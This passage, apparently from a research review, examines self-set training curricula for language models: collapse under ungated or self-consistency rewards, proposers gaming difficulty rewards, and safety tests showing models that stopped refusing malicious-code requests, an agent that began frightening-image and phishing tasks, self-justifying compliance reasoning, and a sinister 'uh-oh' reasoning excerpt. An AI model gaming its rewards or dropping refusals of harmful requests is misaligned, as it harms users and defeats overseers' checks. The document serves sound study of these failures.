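| Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Gate | Python accuracy | Small-language accuracy |
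|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Truthful | Strict | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Self-consistency | Strict | 67% | 63% |
| Own claim | Self-consistency | Strict | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Truthful | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Own claim | Truthful | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Self-consistency | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Own claim | Self-consistency | Off | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |

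In Python, the three gated runs climbed from 14% to around 70%, while the four ungated runs fell below 1%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, even with only one run per setting. The ungated models also got worse at working out a program's input and at writing code.

The strict gate never checks the solver's answers, yet a solver rewarded only for agreeing with itself reached 67%, four points below the solver with the truthful reward.

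### Two routes to collapse

A solver with the self-consistency reward earns the most by giving the same answer every time. Once all 16 attempts agree, GRPO provides no signal to change that answer.

Pu and colleagues measured this as the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy. In both ungated Python runs with the self-consistency reward, the gap reached about 1 within roughly 200 steps, meaning the solver received nearly the full reward while getting almost no answers right. The same two combinations also collapsed in the small language, though less completely, so this kind of failure doesn't require ambiguous Python output.

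Solvers with the truthful reward failed for a different reason. Pu and colleagues conclude that programs with random outputs made the reward uninformative. The gate would have kept these programs out. Results in the small language fit this conclusion, since outputs there are never ambiguous and truthful solvers stayed near their starting accuracy.

Random marks can't be the whole explanation for the Python result, though. A model trained on them should stay roughly where it began, as one did in the experiment by Rad and colleagues, but the Python models fell from 14% to below 1%. Something in the training must have favoured wrong answers to ordinary programs. One possible cause is programs that crash, which also get in when the gate is off. A solver that learned a stock response to crashing programs might then give it for every program.

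### The proposer that checked its answers

In the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, a proposer that checked its problems against Python's real output caused an earlier collapse than one that relied on its own claims, even though checking sounds safer. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox".

A proposer that relies on its own claims can earn full reward by claiming a false output for any program, however messy. One that uses the real output has to write programs that the solver gets wrong, and Pu and colleagues say it concentrates on clean, well-formed ones. Clean programs make it easier for the solver's 16 answers to agree, and the solver is rewarded only for agreement. The true output affects only the proposer's reward, so the solver isn't penalized for agreeing on a wrong answer. If the solver settles on a wrong stock answer, the proposer also earns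 the maximum reward for almost any program.

The evidence for the paradox is a difference in speed between two single runs, both of which ended below 1%. In the small language, the run with the checking proposer ended at 38% and the other at 18%, so checking did less damage there. With the strict gate on, the same combination of rewards reached 67% in Python. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but showing that it is a general rule would take repeated runs.

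### How much leakage the loop could stand

Pu and colleagues next opened the gate partway by letting a fixed share of the programs that failed the check, chosen at random, into the pool. They called this share the leak rate. In these runs, the proposer relied on its own claims and the solver received the self-consistency reward.

With a 5% leak, the gap between reward and real accuracy on the training problems jumped from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate Python problems barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. It was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but only 0.4% with a 40% leak. The gap was an early warning, but measuring it requires true answers, which a system that depends on self-consistency doesn't normally have.

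The researchers also tracked an average over a wider mix of tests. With a 40% leak, it ended at 32.9%, slightly above its starting value of 31.3%, so the model looked unharmed on this figure alone. The average included easier problems and other kinds of task, and the model's score on the Python problems could not fall far because it had started at only 14%. If those problems made up a third of the average, a fall to nearly zero would lower the average by less than 5 points. The failure is much clearer in comparison with the strict gate, where the same average reached 61.9%.

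The 40% figure is unlikely to carry over to other systems, because the share of bad problems in the pool also depends on how many proposals fail the check. If half of them fail, a 40% leak means that 29% of admitted problems are bad. If nine in ten fail, the figure is 78%. Pu and colleagues also note that the loop broke down well before the threshold in Rad and colleagues' theory of noisy marking, but that threshold applies to wrong marks on answers, not to bad problems admitted by a leaky gate.

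Another run kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. It matched the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 48.1%, against 68.6% for the strict run. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that relaxing the gate does harm even after the model has stabilised. But the run with a 5% leak from the start ended at about 67%, and there is no obvious reason why a later leak should do more damage than an earlier one. A more likely explanation is that runs with identical settings can differ a lot.

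Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stopped improving. In the run with truthful rewards, learning was fast for 160 steps while new problems came in, slower until about step 440 while the solver reused old ones, and then stopped. In the strict run of the leak test, fewer than 1% of proposals were entering the pool by the end. The researchers attribute this low share to a requirement that problems match the solver's level, because small leaks did not raise the share.

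### Gate or reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, because a strict gate is enough to keep training stable under any reward they tried and no reward is enough without one. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* misses this point when it reports the study as finding that collapse is the default when either the gate or the reward fails. In the study, gated solvers learned well from a reward that did not use the ground truth.

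The experiments in the small language don't support the claim that no reward is enough on its own. Without a gate, the reward determined the outcome, as solvers with a truthful reward held at 50% and 58% while those with a self-consistency reward fell to 38% and 18%. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself acts as a gate, because its expressions can't have ambiguous results. This is a fair answer, but it narrows the claim to one that solvers need problems with definite answers, whether a filter or the language guarantees them.

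It also doesn't explain the self-consistency runs. They used the same unambiguous language, yet they collapsed without the gate and were stable with it, so the gate must have done something besides removing ambiguity. In the small language, the gate rejects any expression that fails on any of 25 test inputs, for example by dividing by zero. Those failing expressions may have triggered the collapse.

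It is also unclear whether the gate helped truthful solvers in the small language. Each accuracy figure comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the ungated result of 58% is hard to distinguish from either the 53% before training or the 61% with the gate.

The other half of the claim, that a strict gate is enough, conflicts with the DAPO experiment. People wrote those problems for mathematics competitions and nearly all have definite answers, so a gate that checks validity would have let them in. The model still collapsed under a majority-vote reward. Pu and colleagues' gated runs may have been too short to show collapse. They trained on 128 solver answers per step, or about 90,000 answers even after 700 steps. Shafayat and colleagues used 512 per step and had passed 200,000 by the time accuracy peaked. The tasks and other settings also differed, so this comparison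 is only suggestive.

A reward can also fail when the problems are sound and the marks come from a reliable source. *PhysEvolve* (2026) describes a model that practised on physics problems whose answers came from a simulator, and earned partial credit for close answers. When predicting what happens next, it averaged a reward of 0.373 over 100 rounds without a single exact answer. On two other types of problem, it averaged 0.664 and 0.787 with fewer than 7% exactly right. The model had learned to repeat the starting velocities or choose the middle value from a list. A data gate wouldn't have caught this, because nothing was wrong with the problems.

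In Python, an open gate ruins training so quickly that the choice of reward has little effect. The reward affects training much more when the problems have definite answers, especially in long runs.

### Adding a Guide

The theorem-proving study by Bailey and colleagues avoids both weaknesses, because Lean checked the proofs and the proposer received no reward for a theorem that the solver never proved. The curriculum still degenerated when the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty.

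The researchers started with 3,323 theorems that they wanted proved, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. A machine had translated them into Lean, and the researchers had filtered out easy ones and ones that looked unprovable. They used three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, as the proposer, the solver and a third role called the Guide. Each round went as follows:

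1. For each target theorem not yet proved, the proposer saw the target and wrote one simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver made eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checked the proofs.
3. The solver trained on its valid proofs of theorems that it had proved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The proposer trained on a reward that multiplied a difficulty score by the Guide's score. The difficulty score was 1 minus the solve rate, or zero for theorems with no proof and for the easiest 30%.

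The Guide rated each new theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 1 if it contained unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not. Its score was:

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy therefore scored 6 out of 8. Any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scored zero, however relevant it was. The Guide stayed fixed, so the proposer could not change how it scored theorems, much as EURISKO's rules could not alter the protected layer that Lenat added.

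Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, read the resulting theorems, noted their flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The final instructions tell the Guide to mark down conclusions made of several "or" clauses. The Guide was also trained beforehand on 2,048 sample reviews from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model wrote its scores in a usable format only about 55% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that a model can enforce a rule against a known kind of bad problem, but not that it would have identified that kind unaided.

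### What happened without the Guide

Bailey and colleagues ran the system with different parts missing:

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Proposer trains | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best; fitted final solve rate 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Second; fitted final solve rate 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Third |
| No targets shown | No | Yes | No | No better than the solver alone |
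| Solver alone | – | – | – | Fitted final solve rate 7% below the full system's |

Without the Guide, "or" conclusions came to dominate the proposed theorems after about 4 million solver attempts, rising to over 80%, compared with under 10% among the targets. Conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as the targets'. An "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so a proposer can add clauses without making the theorem false. That may be why this form suited a reward for hard but provable theorems. The solver had far more provable theorems to train on than in the full system, but it proved fewer targets.

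Freezing the proposer avoided this collapse but did worse overall than training it on the flawed reward. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer wrote, and had less useful practice left. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also found that training the proposer helped. Without this training, average accuracy on optimisation problems fell from 81.6% to 75.1%.

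Most of the full system's advantage came from showing the proposer target theorems that people had chosen, not from the Guide. The run without targets also lacked a Guide, so it is fairly compared with the No Guide version, which beat the solver alone by a wide margin. Without targets, the proposer wrote many difficult theorems, but they didn't help the solver prove anything new on the list.

The last variation trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. The solver's answers soon stopped varying, and it proved each theorem either on nearly every attempt or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it couldn't learn, and the system ended up no better than a solver trained with CISPO alone. The Guide was working throughout, but it only scores theorems and couldn't make the solver's answers more varied.

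### How much the Guide helped

Bailey and colleagues predicted the final solve rates of 67.1% and 65.5% by fitting a curve to the number of targets proved so far and calculating where it would level off. The rates differ by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems.

They refitted the main curve 100 times, each time using a random half of the data, and the predicted final rate had a standard deviation of 1.1%. They advise caution about differences smaller than that. This threshold is too low, because both of the predictions being compared are uncertain. If each has an independent standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is as large as the effect. Leaving out the last 30% of the data from the main run also lowered its predicted final rate by 1.6%.

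The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence than the fitted curves. But the count of proved theorems can only go up, so a lucky early lead tends to last. Each version was also run only once. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives some idea of how much repeated runs can differ. In its experiments with Python exercises, the standard deviation of average mathematics scores across three runs was 1.1 points for one method and 2.9 for another.

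The same study used the 3,323 Lean theorems in a modified system that showed the proposer a theorem the solver had already proved. One version rewarded the proposer for theorems whose proofs would change the solver in the same way as the proof of the theorem it had seen. By round 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were near-copies of the ones it had seen, and many differed only in the names of variables. Yet averaged over rounds 15 to 115, this version had proved about 3 more targets than one that rewarded difficulty alone and hardly copied.

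The number of targets proved is therefore a poor measure of a curriculum's quality. In both studies the solver also practised on the targets in every round, so it could keep improving when the proposer's theorems were worthless. A degenerate curriculum would probably do more harm in a system like Absolute Zero, which has no human-written problems to practise on. Lean also makes the proposer's job unusually easy. As Bailey and colleagues note, the proposer has to write only a statement, whereas in most other fields it would also have to supply a way of marking the answers.

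## Safety tests before and after self-training

The experiments on collapse measured whether models got better at the kind of problem they practised. A model that sets its own curriculum could improve at those problems and also change in ways nobody intended, such as becoming more willing to help write a computer virus. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such side effects by giving models safety tests before and after self-training. The models became less safe, and two of them almost stopped refusing to write malicious code. It is much less clear that choosing their own problems caused this.

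### Four Absolute Zero models

Shao and colleagues tested four models that Zhao and colleagues had trained with Absolute Zero and released, along with the Qwen2.5 models from which those four were trained. The training consisted of Python puzzles unrelated to safety. Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from one such model's training and found nothing harmful.

They used four tests, each with its own judge:

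- **HarmBench** has 400 harmful requests, which they put to the models directly, without any tricks. A classifier made for the benchmark decides whether each answer is safe.
- **SALAD-Bench** has about 21,000 prompts and its own classifier.
- **HEx-PHI** has 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 scores each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as unsafe.
- **RedCode-Gen** has 160 requests for malicious code, which only the coding models received. GPT-4o scores the answers, and only a clear refusal with no code counts as one.

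The first three columns of results show the share of safe answers, and the last shows the share of refusals:

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
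| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All 14 rates fell. Some of the drops, taken individually, could be due to chance. The 7B base model's drop on HarmBench, for example, is 18 requests out of 400, or about 1.3 standard errors. But SALAD-Bench is so large that random variation in the choice of prompts can't explain its drops of 6 to 9 points.

The most striking result is on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder went from 50 refusals to 1 and the 14B coder from 52 to 8. These drops don't measure how many more working viruses the models wrote, because irrelevant or broken code also counts as not refusing. Absolute Zero scores a refusal as a wrong answer, worth −0.5 at best, so a model has no reason to decline anything during training. After hundreds of steps, it could have a habit of writing code whenever someone asks for it.

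To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on the 7B base and coder models, testing both on HarmBench every 10 steps. Safety trended downwards in both, so it is unlikely that the released models were saved at unusually unsafe points in training. Shao and colleagues conclude that each step of self-improvement makes the model a little less safe. The results fit that conclusion, but they would probably look similar if any kind of further training had this effect.

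### SEAgent

SEAgent learns to use a computer by practising on tasks that get harder as it improves. A separate part of the system writes the tasks. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 cases from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents. The benchmark uses fixed rules to determine whether the agent has completed something unsafe. The rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% before self-training to 55.3% after it.

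Before self-training, the agent refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. After self-training, it opened an image editor and began the task. It also avoided phishing websites less often, and its unsafe completions in those tests rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

Part of the overall rise could be due to the agent becoming more competent. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks went from 13.0% to 40.5% in a code editor and from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor, and an agent that finishes more tasks will finish more harmful ones. Competence can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-4o also judged whether the agent intended something unsafe, and the agent got worse on this measure in most scenarios too.

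The figures for single scenarios are unreliable. In tasks with reCAPTCHA, which websites use to block bots, the rate of unsafe completions fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Each scenario has only about 14 cases, and no total that small can produce both percentages, so the two tests must have counted different numbers of cases.

### The "uh-oh moment"

The "uh-oh moment" that Zhao and colleagues reported occurred at step 132 of training the Llama model. In its reasoning as the proposer, the model wrote a plan to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would keep machine-learning models guessing. It wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans" and added, "This is for the brains behind the future."

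Zhao and colleagues mention "several instances" of such text but give no count, and they print only one example.

Most of the passage restates the proposer's instructions to write hard puzzles for a "test subject", though it sounds sinister out of context. The model added "less intelligent humans" and "the brains behind the future" itself. These phrases may mean very little, since in another example from the paper the same model reasons that a variable contains the word "codecandide", which appears nowhere in the program.

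One passage of reasoning is weak evidence about a model's aims. A language model can write a villain's speech because the preceding words resemble a story, and then do nothing unusual. To get stronger evidence, researchers could give the same proposer prompts to the original Llama model and to checkpoints from throughout training, have judges who don't know which is which mark the worrying passages, and count them. If these passages became more common, researchers could then check whether the model acted any differently after writing one.

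### The missing comparison

Shao and colleagues report no model that trained for equally long on problems chosen by people, so the decline could come from further training in general. They did take the correctly solved problems from the 7B coder's self-play and train a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate the solutions. Its HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, more than twice the drop for the model trained by reinforcement learning, which fell to 63.5%. Both models learned from the same self-set curriculum, so the training method evidently matters a great deal, regardless of who sets the problems.

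The closest substitute for the missing control is a study of reinforcement learning on human-chosen problems. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after this training. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average. Training on worked solutions instead raised it by about 25 points.

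One of their models, SimpleRL-Zoo, started from the same 7B base model as Absolute Zero and practised on human-chosen mathematics problems. Across the five sets combined, its rate of harmful answers rose from about 26.0% to 28.6%, though a second judge in the same study, which scored how harmful each answer was, found no clear rise. Absolute Zero's version went from 36.0% to 40.5% on HarmBench. The two rises differ by about 2 points, with a standard error of nearly 4, and the requests, prompts and training all differed, so the comparison gives no evidence either way about whether self-set problems did extra damage.

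The change also varied between models. Much of the average fall of 3.2 points came from models specialised in mathematics, which were very unsafe to begin with. On the largest set of requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 62.6% to 38.0% for one of these models, but rose from 9.9% to 15.7% for an instruction-trained model with 32 billion parameters.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theory of why safety should survive. They treat an answer as following one of several paths, each with a chance *g* of being correct and a chance *s* of being safe. Training multiplies the probability of a path by a weight *w* = e^(*g*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and then rescales. The change in safety is then at most

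|covariance of *s* and *w*| / average of *w*

If correct paths are no more or less safe than others, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. But the formula applies to one prompt at a time. Training on mathematics includes no harmful requests, so responses to them earn no reward, *w* is the same for every path, and the theory predicts no change. Real training alters parameters that all prompts share, so practice on mathematics can still affect refusals.

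Training on ordinary problems sometimes makes models much more likely to comply with harmful requests. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 such requests to models trained on mathematics, science or coding problems. The models complied less than 5% of the time before this training and 60% to 95% of the time after it. Most were trained on worked solutions, but some were trained only by reinforcement learning, including one on 47,000 mathematics problems. Many produced reasoning that justified complying. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model produced reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this.

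These results are hard to reconcile with those of Cho and colleagues. The scoring explains at most part of the difference. Yong and Bach set their threshold at 2 on a five-point scale of harmfulness, so fairly mild help may count as harmful. Still, a model can clearly stop refusing many harmful requests without choosing its own training problems.

Some papers also argue that self-training is inherently risky. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) derives conditions under which a self-evolving system cut off from outside input must drift away from its safety criteria. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that self-play may amplify unsafe reasoning because nothing supervises the intermediate steps. Neither argument quantifies how much of the decline in a run like Absolute Zero's comes from the choice of problems.

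Running Shao and colleagues' safety tests on SimpleRL-Zoo could narrow the gap without any new training. SimpleRL-Zoo and Absolute Zero's 7B base version are both public, and their overall benchmark averages were almost identical in Zhao and colleagues' tests, at 46.3 and 46.8.

### Models with more safety to lose

The Absolute Zero models are also poorly suited to testing for a loss of safety, because they had little safety training to lose. Companies usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests after its initial training on text, and base models haven't had that later training. *SafeEvo* (2026) did find some safety-related components in Qwen2.5-7B after text training alone. But a base model can also be marked "safe" for rambling or missing the point of a request, so its safe rate can fall when self-training makes its answers more coherent, even though it was never refusing.

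Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, avoid this problem by starting with three small models that companies had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They ran Absolute Zero and another self-training method for 500 steps each. At the start, the models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps and then levelled off at around 70% to 75%. So the decline isn't limited to base models, and it seems to slow down, which Shao and colleagues couldn't have seen in a 200-step run. Shao and colleagues also tested AgentGen, which started from an instruction-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters and learned from planning tasks in environments it had generated. It too did worse on a safety test for agents after this training.

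Liu and colleagues compare self-training with and without added safety constraints, which doesn't separate the effect of self-set problems from the effect of further training. A rough comparison is possible with one of the models that Cho and colleagues tested, an instruction-trained 7-billion-parameter model that practised on human-chosen coding problems. Its rate of harmful answers rose by less than 3 points on each of the five sets, whereas refusals fell by about 25 points under self-training. This is the best evidence so far that self-set problems do additional harm, but it is weak because Liu and colleagues used smaller models and the tests were different, and Yong and Bach's results suggest the opposite.

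### Gaming that spreads

A self-set curriculum might also change a model's aims indirectly, by teaching it to game its score. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether gaming leads to other misaligned behavior, using a reinforcement learning environment built with exploitable scoring. Models that learned to exploit the scoring also behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment. The result held over four or five training runs per setting and replicates earlier work by others.

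The study includes a control that Shao and colleagues lack, a group of models trained without the loopholes. These models were less misaligned afterwards, so the extra misalignment came from the gaming rather than from training itself. Misalignment also fell when the researchers used inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt presents the exploit as acceptable. This suggests that what a model learns from gaming depends partly on whether it was breaking a rule.

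People built that environment, so the study doesn't test problems that a model sets for itself. It also doesn't readily explain the Absolute Zero results, because Python checked the answers and nobody has reported that those solvers gamed the checks. A better test case would be a solver trained on majority votes that has collapsed into giving one stock answer. Running the same misalignment tests on that solver would show whether the gaming had affected its other behavior.

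### Lost refusals or changed aims

The test for objective drift given earlier was whether a new tendency persists without the training reward. The loss of refusals meets that test, because the models received no reward during the safety tests, and Shao and colleagues even used a different prompt format from the one in training. But a model that stops refusing hasn't necessarily started to pursue a new objective. It may just do whatever the user asks, including things it used to refuse.

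A model can refuse less often even when its parameters don't change. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model saved notes on strategies that had worked. With the notes in its prompt, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Because its parameters were the same, deleting the notes would restore the original behaviour. *SEABench* (2026) found related failures in 89 of 240 tests of agents that update their own memory. Often a note had lost the context showing when it applied.

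Yong and Bach came closer to measuring what had changed inside a model. Their trained models still labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests as unsafe when asked, so they could still recognize harmful requests. The internal activity of one model showed a much stronger tendency to comply than that of the model it came from. When the researchers artificially strengthened its internal signal that a request was harmful, it refused more often. Including as few as 50 safety examples in training also raised refusals above 95%. These results suggest that training had weakened the models' tendency to refuse, and they can be explained without assuming that the models had gained a new goal.

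Telling the two apart would take tests that pull in different directions:

| Test | If only refusals are lost | If aims have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, mixed with harmless ones that look similar | Complies more with the harmful ones | May comply more, or may not |
| Asking whether a request is harmful | Usually answers correctly | May also answer correctly |
| Ordinary tasks with a chance to pursue something else at the user's expense | Does the task as before | Takes the chance more often, in many settings |
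| The same tasks after brief retraining on refusals | Nothing unusual remains | Still takes the chance |

The tests include harmless requests because refusal rates on harmful requests are misleading on their own. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model whose unsafe behaviour fell from 26% to 0.1% after training, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 74%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything passes every safety test that only measures refusals of harmful requests.

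Only the third row bears directly on objective drift, and Shao and colleagues' tests of the Absolute Zero models included nothing like it. In such a test, a user could ask a model trained on its own puzzles for the simplest possible program, to see whether the model makes it needlessly hard to follow. A single hard-to-follow program could be a habit carried over from training. A changed aim would be the better explanation if the model also turned unrelated tasks into puzzles, accepted a worse result to do so, and carried on after the user told it to stop.

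To attribute a drop in safety to the self-set curriculum, researchers would need to train at least three copies of one starting model, with the same algorithm and number of updates. The first copy writes its own problems, the second trains on problems chosen by people, and the third trains on the first copy's problems in the same order but never writes any. A difference in safety between the second and third copies would come from the problems themselves, and a difference between the first and third would come from writing them. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) uses a similar design for agents that learn from experience, replacing malicious tasks with benign ones while keeping the number of tasks, the tools and the timing of updates the same.

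The tests would also have to be large. With HarmBench's 400 requests, the difference between two copies has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which could easily hide an effect the size of those in the Absolute Zero models. With the larger SALAD-Bench, the standard error is under half a point. Each copy would also need several training runs, because a larger test doesn't reduce the variation between runs.

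## Tests of ways to keep a self-set curriculum on course

Lenat kept EURISKO on course with code that its rules could not change and with regular reviews of its results. Such reviews would take too long for a system that writes thousands of problems, so builders have looked for faster ways to bring in something the system doesn't control. Examples include the data gate, the Guide, a few human-written problems, a collection of documents, or an outside judge. Most of these methods raise benchmark scores by a few points. It is much less clear whether they also prevent gaming or a loss of safety, because few of the tests measured either.

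### A small supply of human problems

R-Few, which Yu and colleagues built on R-Zero's code, mixes human-written problems into the loop. These are a random 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 problems from the web. The proposer sees up to five of the human problems as examples before writing a question. The solver practises on both human and proposed problems that it gets right between 30% and 70% of the time. The human problems come with answers, but the answers to the proposed ones still come from a majority vote.

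The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3. General-Reasoner is a model that trained on the whole of WebInstruct.

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The larger model's lead over General-Reasoner comes entirely from AMC, a set of competition problems on which it scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner scored 64.8. AMC and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, account for more than half of its 3-point gain over R-Zero.

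R-Few's solver practises on 11,600 human problems with answers, which would probably have helped without any self-play. The paper also lacks a comparison with a solver trained only on those problems, which would show how much the self-set curriculum added.

Yu and colleagues removed other parts of the 8-billion-parameter system. Without training for the proposer, the mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 and the general average from 38.9 to 37.4. (The paper's text gives smaller drops, 1.9 and 1.0, that don't match its table.) Skipping the proposer's warm-up, a short stage that taught it the required format, lowered the two averages by 1.9 and 1.0 points, and dropping the difficulty filter lowered them by 1.9 and 0.8. All of these versions kept the human problems, so the results don't show whether those problems helped more as examples for the proposer or as practice for the solver.

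The variety of R-Zero's questions, measured by counting different two-word sequences, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It recovered only as the questions became much longer, and a longer question contains more word pairs even if the mathematics is the same. R-Few's questions stayed roughly the same in length and variety. Both systems' questions got harder for the untrained model. Yu and colleagues argue that R-Zero's were harder mainly because they were long, and call this reward hacking. That is plausible, but comparing questions of equal length would be a better test.

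People can also steer the model through their choice of human examples. When the researchers drew the examples from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject.

R-Few can still fail in the same ways as majority voting. Its proposer might also learn to reword the examples it sees. The paper describes a term that would encourage this by rewarding questions that resemble the human ones, but the published formula omits that term.

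### Answers from documents the solver can't see

In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question with an answer from the text. The solver, which is the same model in another role, sees only the question. Its answer is checked against one taken from text the model didn't write, instead of against a majority vote, and the documents need no labels.

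If *s* is the solve rate over eight attempts, the proposer's reward is

exp(−(*s*(1 − *s*) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The score is 1 for four correct answers out of eight, 0.82 for two, 0.37 for one and 0.04 for none. A badly formatted question scores −0.1.

Even with an answer key, the proposer still has an incentive to set bad questions. Suppose it writes a four-option multiple-choice question about how many chairs a passage says are in a village hall. The solver can only guess, so it is right a quarter of the time, and the proposer's reward averages about 0.68. The proposer gets more for a sound question that the solver has an even chance of answering, about 0.91 on average. The proposer is instructed to write questions that the solver can answer without the document, but the automatic check covers only the format.

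Liu, Jin and colleagues tested SPICE on four models and eleven benchmarks, and ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero themselves for comparison:

| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

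These averages need an independent rerun. In 19 of the 44 individual results behind SPICE's column, its score equals the best score of any other version of the same model, to the last printed digit. Five of these ties are on the AIME competitions, where each score is an average over 32 runs, so coincidence is unlikely. R-Few's comparison with SPICE is not an independent check, because Yu and colleagues copied the SPICE scores from the original paper. By those figures, SPICE is 0.7 points ahead of R-Few with the smaller Qwen3 model and 1.3 points behind with the larger.

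In the most relevant experiment, the smaller Qwen3 model trained without the documents and reached 40.7 instead of 43.9, so the documents accounted for roughly 3 of the 8 points it had gained. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer, the same solver reached 43.0, which suggests that a knowledgeable proposer can provide much of the documents' benefit.

The shape of the reward mattered too. Absolute Zero's reward gave 40.7, R-Zero's gave 43.6 and SPICE's gave 44.9. This conflicts with the test by Chae and colleagues, in which a reward that peaked at a solve rate of one half did slightly worse than Absolute Zero's. The two tests used different problems, so both results could be right, but neither supports a general rule about the best shape.

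Later proposers wrote harder questions. A solver saved at step 200 answered 55% of the questions from a proposer saved at the same step, but only 35% of those from the final proposer. Questions can also get harder by becoming more obscure, but that doesn't seem to be what happened in the paper's example. There, the proposer went from asking for the Moon's diameter to asking how far away a star must be for a given moon to eclipse it exactly.

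Producing SPICE's answer key takes extra computing time, because the proposer makes up to 1,024 attempts per document to get a valid question. The key can also be wrong if a document contains errors or the proposer misreads it.

### Rewarding progress towards chosen problems

*CompassPlay* lets the proposer write any problem but rewards problems that should help the solver with a fixed set of others. It identifies these by comparing gradients. A problem's gradient lists how much the solver's error on that problem would grow if each parameter increased slightly, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If two problems' gradients point in similar directions, training on one should reduce the error on the other.

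Suppose a solver had only two parameters, and the gradient for the reference problems was (3, 4). The table shows three proposed problems and how a training step on each, with a step size of 0.01, would change the error on the reference problems.

| Problem | Gradient | Fall in reference error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| B | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (10, 0) | 0.30 | 0.60 |

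For A, the fall is 0.01 × (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) = 0.24. The cosine divides the bracketed sum, 24, by the lengths of the two gradients, 5 and 5, to get 0.96. A difficulty reward would treat all three problems alike if they had the same solve rate. C reduces the reference error most, but only because its gradient is long. CompassPlay uses the cosine as its reward so that a proposer can't earn more just by finding problems with longer gradients. In single runs, the cosine beat the undivided sum by 2.3 points in coding and 3.0 in mathematics.

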